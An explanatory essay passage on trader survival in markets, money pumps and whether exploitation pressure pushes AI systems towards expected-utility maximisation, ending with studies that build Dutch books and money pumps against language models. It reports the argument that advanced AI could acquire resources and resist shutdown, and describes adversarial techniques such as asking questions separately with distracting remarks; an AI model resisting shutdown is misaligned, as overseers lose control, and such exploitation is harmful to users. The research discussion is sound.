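A trader vanishes if her consumption shrinks towards zero, and otherwise survives. In complete markets, survival depends only on how accurate a trader's beliefs are and how patient she is. If the same random event occurs in every period, Blume and Easley summarise both in a survival index:

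ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here β is the trader's discount factor, which is closer to 1 the more patient she is. The sum runs over the possible states, where p is a state's true probability and q is the probability the trader gives it. The sum is zero if her beliefs are correct and larger the more inaccurate they are. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's will vanish.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ann knows this, while Carl thinks the coin is fair. They start with equal wealth, are equally patient, and both have logarithmic utility, so each divides their investments between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they assign. A security that pays $1 on heads is initially priced at 55 cents, the average of their beliefs. Each head multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Carl's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. These are the same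 factors as for the Kelly bettor, so after 60 heads in 100 tosses, Ann has about 7.5 times as much as Carl. As she becomes richer relative to Carl, the price moves towards the true probability.

Carl can make up for his mistake by saving more. With logarithmic utility, a trader with discount factor β spends a fraction 1 − β of her wealth each round. If Ann's discount factor is 0.96 and Carl's is 0.99, she spends 4% and he spends 1%. This difference of 3 percentage points is greater than the 2% a round that he loses through his mistaken beliefs, so Ann's share of the wealth shrinks towards zero even though she is right about the coin.

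A trader's attitude to risk does not affect who survives because, in complete markets, traders keep trading until no further exchange would benefit both sides. For any two traders, this means that:

β₁ᵗ × P₁ × u₁′(c₁) = k × β₂ᵗ × P₂ × u₂′(c₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities the traders gave to everything that has happened up to time t, u′(c) is how much each trader values a little more consumption, and k is a constant. If trader 1 has the lower survival index, β₁ᵗ × P₁ shrinks towards zero compared with β₂ᵗ × P₂. For the two sides to stay equal, extra consumption must become ever more valuable to trader 1 compared with trader 2. The total amount of goods is limited, so extra consumption cannot become worthless to trader 2, and trader 1's consumption must therefore shrink towards zero. Her attitude to risk can affect how quickly this happens but cannot prevent it.

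Blume and Easley show that when markets are incomplete, attitudes to risk can matter and the market selection hypothesis fails. The hypothesis may also fail if the economy grows too quickly. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026) shows that an investor whose share of consumption falls to zero can still influence the prices of long-term bonds.

Blume and Easley's theorem compares expected-utility maximisers only with each other, so it doesn't show whether they outlast agents that break the axioms. Carl is as consistent as Ann, but he still disappears from the market unless he saves more.

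### Surviving with the wrong beliefs

Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, compares agents outside the standard theory. In the usual model, a single number determines both how much someone dislikes risk and how much they dislike consumption that varies over time. Recursive preferences separate the two, with γ measuring the dislike of risk and ρ the dislike of variation over time. If γ is greater than ρ, the agent would rather learn a gamble's result early, even when it can do nothing with the information.

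Borovička's economy has two types of agent with the same recursive preferences but permanently different beliefs about economic growth. Three things affect how fast each type's wealth grows when that type holds almost none of the total:

- Optimists hold more risky assets, which usually pay more on average.
- Extreme investments fluctuate more, which slows long-run growth, as it did for the bettor who staked 40%.
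- Agents who expect high returns may save more.

The table applies the formulas in QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on Borovička's model, to an invented economy. Growth has a volatility of 2% a year and γ is 10. The optimists overestimate annual growth by one percentage point, while the other agents estimate it correctly. The figures show how much faster the poorer type's wealth grows than the richer type's, in percentage points a year.

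| | Optimists are poor, ρ = ⅔ | Accurate agents are poor, ρ = ⅔ | Optimists are poor, ρ = 10 (standard utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return for taking risk | +1.000 | +1.500 | +1.000 |
| Effect of fluctuations | −0.225 | −0.025 | −0.225 |
| Difference in saving | +1.125 | +0.125 | −2.025 |
| Total | +1.900 | +1.600 | −1.250 |

With recursive preferences, optimists and agents with accurate beliefs both survive, because whichever group is nearly wiped out recovers. The optimists recover mainly by saving more, because they expect high returns, while the accurate agents recover by betting against assets that the optimists have overpriced. With standard utility, the optimists save less instead and vanish.

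QuantEcon shows that both types can survive only if γ is greater than ρ. In part of that range, according to Borovička's 2013 working paper, agents with wrong beliefs can survive alongside accurate ones, however wrong those beliefs are. If agents dislike risk enough, the more optimistic ones take over the economy even when their beliefs are less accurate. Their wealth doesn't show that they decided well, since they might have saved less if they had known the true growth rate. The model also doesn't test whether agents survive money pumps, because their preferences are consistent over time.

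### Learning and the cost of thought

None of these theorems takes into account the work of calculating, which can be considerable. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) doesn't either, but it compares expected-utility maximisers with traders who use a less demanding method. Both kinds of trader want their wealth to grow as fast as possible.

A Bayesian trader starts with a list of possible models of the market, updates their probabilities as results come in, and invests accordingly. A no-regret learner works without such a list, adjusting its investments in response to its returns so that its average growth rate approaches that of the best fixed mix of investments in hindsight. A trader's regret is how far the logarithm of its wealth falls short of what that mix would have achieved. Easley and colleagues prove that a trader survives only if its regret never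 exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount.

If a Bayesian considers a finite list of models that includes the true one, her expected regret stays below a fixed limit, and she drives out no-regret learners, whose regret keeps growing slowly. But if every model on her list is even slightly wrong, her regret grows in proportion to time and the no-regret learners drive her out. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but she considers only 59% and 65%. She will settle on 59% and lose about 0.02% a round compared with someone who knows the truth. A no-regret learner whose total regret is half the natural logarithm of the number of rounds will overtake her after about 24,000 rounds. Small random errors in updating can also eliminate a Bayesian. A trader who tries to calculate everything correctly may therefore lose to one whose method tolerates errors better, though perhaps only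 after a very long time.

Kelly's rule has a connection with the cost of information. Whitmeyer (2026), in *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow*, uses a 2023 result by Robson and colleagues about an agent whose information costs rise the more closely its choices depend on the facts. The overall frequency with which this agent chooses each option equals the share of wealth that a Kelly investor would put into it. For example, a Kelly investor who can hold cash or an asset that is equally likely to halve or quadruple in value puts five-sixths of her money in the asset. The agent with information costs, facing the logarithms of the same payoffs, chooses the asset five times out of six. The equivalence is mathematical, and the Kelly investor herself has no information costs.

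Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, does include cognitive costs. In Zhang's model, disciplined traders profit from the mistakes of traders who rely on shortcuts or emotion, while the second group benefits from the more accurate prices and easier trading that the first group provides. Whichever group performs better grows. In one example, where x is the share of disciplined traders, the two groups' performance is:

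Disciplined: 1 + (1 − x) − 0.4

Shortcuts: 1 + 0.6x

The 0.4 is the extra cost of discipline. The two are equal at x = 0.375, so the market settles with 37.5% disciplined traders, whatever mix it starts with. If the extra cost were 1 or more, the disciplined traders would disappear. Traders using shortcuts would disappear only if discipline cost at least 0.6 less than shortcuts. If each group harmed the other instead, the starting mix would determine which one took over.

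Zhang's model shows that shortcuts can survive when thinking is costly, but Zhang assumes the benefits and costs that produce this result and does not test them against market data. The model's disciplined traders are just better at processing information and need not satisfy the axioms.

### When exploiters compete

Inconsistent traders may be safer if several exploiters compete for their business. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that nobody in a competitive market makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. The theorem covers people whose preferences change over time, even if they don't expect the change, as long as they value consumption on each date separately.

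Laibson's 2018 lecture *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* gives the example of a consumer who has 3 units of food for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. She gives every later day half the weight of the present one. On the first day she gives the second and third days equal weight and expects to go on doing so, but when the second day arrives she will give it twice the weight of the third.

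| | With one trader | With competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.50, 1.50 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single trader can offer terms she will barely accept each time. He first evens out her food across her last two days, then reverses the exchange, and keeps about 5.6% of her food. If traders compete, they undercut one another until one day's food trades one for one with another's. She still changes her mind twice, but ends up with the same food she started with.

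Gustafsson's reply to Etchart, that victims would still lose their money if exploiters competed, is therefore wrong for this kind of inconsistency. It may be right for cyclic preferences, which the theorem does not cover. Competing traders might reduce the coffee drinker's fee to what each swap costs them, but he would still pay that cost each time he completed the cycle.

Trading costs also weaken the protection for Laibson's consumer. If each trade took even a little of her food, she would make both trades and finish with less than she had at the start. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, found that these losses are plausible only for people who are wrong about their own future behaviour.

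A consumer can also make herself worse off without a sure loss. Suppose she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for the three days. In a competitive market, she again ends up with 3, 2 and 1. This is not a money pump, because she has more food on the first day. But by her preferences on each of the three days, she would have been better off not trading.

Competition may not protect people from charges they fail to anticipate, either. Laibson describes a model of bank accounts he developed with Xavier Gabaix. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 to provide, and half its customers pay $60 in fees they did not expect. Competition reduces the price of opening an account to $70. The unwary customers pay $130 in total, while the careful ones pay $70 and put in effort worth, say, $10 to avoid the fees. A rival could explain the fees and offer an account without surprise fees for $100. But customers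 who understood the explanation would do better to stay with the first bank and avoid its fees, so the rival has no reason to warn them.

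## Whether exploitation pressure makes AI systems utility maximisers

Some AI researchers have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation and other dominated strategies.
2. A system can avoid them only by acting as an expected-utility maximiser.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as expected-utility maximisers.

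People who make this argument often add that such a system could be dangerous, because acquiring resources and resisting shutdown would help it achieve most goals. Gustafsson could ignore how often pumps occur because he was asking what rationality requires. The AI argument is a prediction about what systems will do, so it depends on how often pumps occur and how much a system must give up to avoid them.

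The argument seems to have originated in a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who claimed to derive expected utility theory from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Yudkowsky developed it in two essays, arguing in 2015 that sufficiently optimised agents would appear coherent, and in 2019 that anyone who avoids self-defeating choices will act as though they had a utility function.

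### What the cited theorems prove

Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that none of the theorems people cite for the second premise states it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses, and neither does Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book theorems do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, so the coffee drinker could satisfy them and still have cyclic preferences. Thornley also found that Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity in his derivation. Omohundro adapted his argument about lotteries from Green, who had assumed both.

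The complete class theorem comes closest, because it does concern dominated policies. Suppose a shopkeeper has to order stock before she knows the weather, and these are her utilities:

| Order | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 4 | 0 |
| Sun hats | 0 | 4 |
| A few of each | 1 | 1 |

If she tosses a coin to choose between umbrellas and sun hats, she gets an average utility of 2 in either weather, so ordering a few of each is dominated. Ordering a few of each also fails to maximise expected utility, whatever the chance of rain. If that chance is r, umbrellas have an expected utility of 4r and sun hats 4(1 − r), and at least one of these is always 2 or more. The theorem generalises this link between avoiding dominated policies and maximising expected utility.

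But we could fill in the table only because the shopkeeper can rank all the results. If one order led to the Fabergé egg and another to the wedding album, with a preferential gap between the two, no single set of utilities would describe her preferences. The theorem assumes completeness and transitivity, so it cannot show that an agent whose preferences violate either assumption will choose dominated policies.

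A critic replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. His definition covers only theorems that assume nothing except the absence of dominated strategies and conclude that the agent has a utility function. The critic argued that all theorems have conditions, and that people summarising them in English rarely list every one. The critic also proved a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on every switch between possible worlds. If the agent would pay 3 cents to go from A to B and 2 cents to go from B to C, it must demand at least 5 cents to return to A. Otherwise a trader could profit by taking it from A to B to C and back to A.

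Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it rules out only cycles, and an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. By the end, the two agreed about what the theorems prove and disagreed mainly about words. Thornley's point still matters for the prediction, since an agent that remembers what it has turned down can have preferential gaps and avoid money pumps. The critic had a different worry, that the argument doesn't show that an AI system will have goals at all.

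### Three ways the prediction can fail

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) answers no to three questions: whether a money pump supports each axiom of expected utility theory, whether advanced AI systems will avoid money pumps, and whether knowing that they maximise expected utility would be useful.

Against the first claim, he argues that no money pump supports continuity. For example, an AI system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of it, however small. This would not necessarily make the system easy to cheat. If a swindler offered to prevent infinite suffering for £100, the system would have to consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

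Bales thinks we could respond by dropping continuity or by keeping it as a simplifying assumption. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if we only want to model a system's behaviour. He may be right within a single series of trades but not across separate ones, as the exchange between Wentworth and Petersen suggested.

The case for the second claim is that developers will work hard to make systems more capable, abandon the weaker ones, and use AI to improve the rest. If exploitability makes a system less capable, this process should make systems less exploitable. Bales replies that company boards also face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote. Even if each of three directors has a consistent ranking, their majority votes can form a cycle, as the rankings of the flats by rent, size and location did. Presumably boards still vote because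 exploitation is rare or voting has other advantages.

Exploiting an AI system would require someone who knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them, and has something suitable to trade. If its preferences form a cycle that includes a rare mineral, a trader without the mineral can't exploit them. Consistent preferences also wouldn't protect the system from lies, threats or better-informed investors. Teaching it about financial markets might save it more money than putting the same effort into making its preferences consistent. Bales also points out that maximising expected utility is computationally difficult, which led Sempere to prefer shortcuts.

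Bales therefore expects only that these pressures will push advanced systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, mostly in situations that those systems often encounter or where exploitation is a serious risk.

Bales objects to the third claim on the familiar ground that any behaviour maximises some utility function if we can redescribe the outcomes freely. To predict a system's behaviour, we need to know something about its goals. If its utility is the number of chess games it wins, at any time and in any place, we might expect it to acquire computers and avoid being switched off. But that prediction depends mostly on the goal, and the axioms add little. Bales recommends using expected utility theory alongside game theory and looser ideas of goal-directed behaviour.

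### A force towards coherence

Katja Grace argued in 2021 that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. She reasoned that an agent that notices it is losing money for nothing has a reason to stop, so its preferences should become more consistent. Her conclusion is weaker than the original one because a force can be small and other forces can oppose it.

One reply is that an incoherent agent need not see its losses as a reason to change. Suppose an agent considers an apple exactly as good as $1 and exactly as good as $2. It will exchange $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1. It has lost a dollar, but both trades were fair by its own standards, which imply that $1 is as good as $2. If it also prefers having more money, its judgements conflict, but the conflict doesn't determine which one it should give up. Similarly, the coffee drinker dislikes losing three cents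 but considers each swap an improvement, so it is unclear why he should change his preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

People who lose money through preference reversals usually become more consistent. An AI system might not, but pressure to be consistent could still come from outside it. For example, a robot might always want to move towards the apples when it is near the carrots, towards the bananas when it is near the apples, and towards the carrots when it is near the bananas. It might walk between them until its battery runs out, even with no trader involved. That might be a good use of energy by the robot's own preferences, but its owner would probably replace it.

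### Adversaries, developers and self-modification

Exploitation pressure can come from adversaries, from selection by developers or markets, or from changes a system makes to itself. It favours complying with the axioms only if the gains from complying exceed the losses.

Adversaries may find it easier to exploit software than people. A trader with his own copy of a system can test millions of offers in private, and an offer that works on one copy will probably work on the others. But the developer can spread the cost of consistency over every copy. Suppose a company could make its shopping assistant fully consistent for $1 million, and the assistant makes a billion purchases. Consistency would then cost a tenth of a cent per purchase, which is worthwhile if traders would otherwise take $10 on more than one purchase in 10,000.

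The company may have cheaper defences, such as a spending limit or a rule against buying back something the assistant has just sold. Adversaries therefore create strong pressure for full consistency only if they find new tricks faster than the company can block them one by one, and those tricks are more profitable than ordinary fraud.

Selection by developers favours consistency when inconsistency worsens a system's performance on whatever they measure. Forecasting provides some evidence of this. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of the events it forecast, its forecasts gave a bettor fewer opportunities for a guaranteed profit, although the training did not target consistency.

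Developers could also train for consistency directly. Andrews proposes penalising a model when no probabilities or utility function could explain its answers. This could be inexpensive because a computer can generate the questions and check the answers for consistency without an answer key. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models against an adversary that searches for Dutch books. Andrews warns that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible goals.

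But developers may have reasons to tolerate inconsistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a training method that does not assume that preferences are transitive, because combining many people's judgements can produce cyclic preferences, as on the company board. The survey found no tests of whether models trained in such ways make consistent choices.

Exploitation pressure is strong enough to make AI systems utility maximisers only if a system with consistent preferences also outperforms one whose developer spent the same money on something else, such as better forecasts. Market competition does not guarantee this, because the theorem about which traders survive compares maximisers only with one another.

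Omohundro emphasised self-modification, because an AI system might be able to rewrite its own code to remove a vulnerability. Bales doubts that we should expect this, and points out that a system with cyclic preferences may have a reason not to build a consistent successor. If the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. Suppose the successor would choose A over C, the system values having C instead of A at $5, and the choice will arise 100 times. If money pumps would take $60 in total, building the consistent successor would save $60 but cost $500 by the system's present preferences.

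This pressure is therefore strongest when a system expects large losses from pumps, can change its preferences reliably, and does not much mind giving up the preferences that make it exploitable. Even then, it might prefer to protect its money by committing itself to a plan or, if it has preferential gaps, by adopting Thornley's policy, neither of which would make it a utility maximiser.

### How consistent language models are

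Researchers have begun to test whether language models have consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated the questions with the options swapped.

They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. The chance of choosing X over Y is:

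P(X ≻ Y) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average utilities of X and Y, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose X about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with an expected 25% for random answers. Larger models also assigned lotteries values closer to their expected utility.

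Even a low rate of cycles could give a trader many opportunities. There are about 20.7 million triples among 500 outcomes, so if 0.5% were cyclic, there would be more than 100,000 cycles. Many of these might result from random variation in choices between options that the model values almost equally, but a trader can sometimes exploit random choices too.

The forced choice also makes completeness hard to test. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but when a model must answer "A" or "B", its answer cannot show a preferential gap. To detect a gap, they would have to slightly improve one of the options.

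A model's choices between pairs of options may also be poor predictors of its behaviour elsewhere. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the original procedure with seven models and four subjects (religion, animals, countries and policy). The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices not used to fit them, and the models' preferences passed the transitivity checks. But the study reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

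Other tests have had mixed results:

- Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods. Its average consistency score was above 0.997 in all four areas they tested. Dutch adults averaged 0.88 on the same scale, though in a different task.
- Tak and colleagues, also according to Andrews, found widespread violations of the VNM axioms, but fewer when models did more reasoning before answering.
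- *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten of Meta's Llama models on gambles. Violations were rare and appeared only in versions with extra training for conversation or following instructions.
- *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found high transitivity, but also found that economically irrelevant features affected the models' choices.
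- Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items and for exchanging one item for another. If the person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a vase, they should pay $10 to exchange the vase for the lamp. No single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

### Building pumps and Dutch books against models

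Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) built money pumps from language models' intransitive preferences and Dutch books from their incoherent probabilities.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a trader could gain from incoherent probabilities. They asked 15 models to forecast stock returns, using 100 combinations of a stock and a date. For each, they asked about 14 overlapping ranges for the next day's return, with each question in a separate session. In one particularly incoherent case, a model's answers allowed these bets:

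| Event | Model's probability | Trader's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Small fall | 40.00% | Buys a $1 ticket for 40.00 cents |
| Small rise | 38.33% | Buys a $1 ticket for 38.33 cents |
| Either of these | 81.67% | Sells a $1 ticket for 81.67 cents |

Whatever the stock does, the tickets' payouts cancel out, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents per dollar of tickets. Across all 100 cases, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence.

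Most of Andrews and Sarkar's further experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. It gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation explains little of its incoherence. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made its forecasts less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions at once, the incoherence almost disappeared.

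Consistency may therefore be easy to achieve when a model can see all the related questions together, but an adversary would have good reason to ask them separately and add distracting remarks. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) shows that a system can also be open to a Dutch book when each of its components is coherent, much as a board of three directors can be inconsistent even though each director is consistent.

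*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates how much a trader could take if a model's current forecast differs from the forecast it should expect to make after learning more. If D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to any event, the largest share of the model's wealth that a trader can be certain of taking, when neither side can bet more than it has, is:

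D / (1 + D)

If the model gives rain a 50% chance now, but its forecasts after the next weather report will average 60%, D is 0.1 and the trader can take about 9%.

*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word is certain to have incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences. Even if this is true, the inconsistencies could be too small to be worth exploiting, as GPT-OSS-120B's were when it answered all the questions together.

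Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody could trade at the models' stated probabilities, so the profits in their test measure incoherence rather than real earnings. The test also concerns beliefs, not preferences.

Consistent survey answers do not show that a model can resist exploitation. A model loses nothing when its survey answers conflict, whereas a trader can choose the order of his offers, repeat them and learn from each refusal. A model with inconsistent answers might also do well against a trader if it kept a record of its trades and stopped when it was losing. Researchers could test this by giving models a budget and a task that requires money, letting a trader adapt his offers to their replies, and comparing how much money each model has left with the resources it used to decide.
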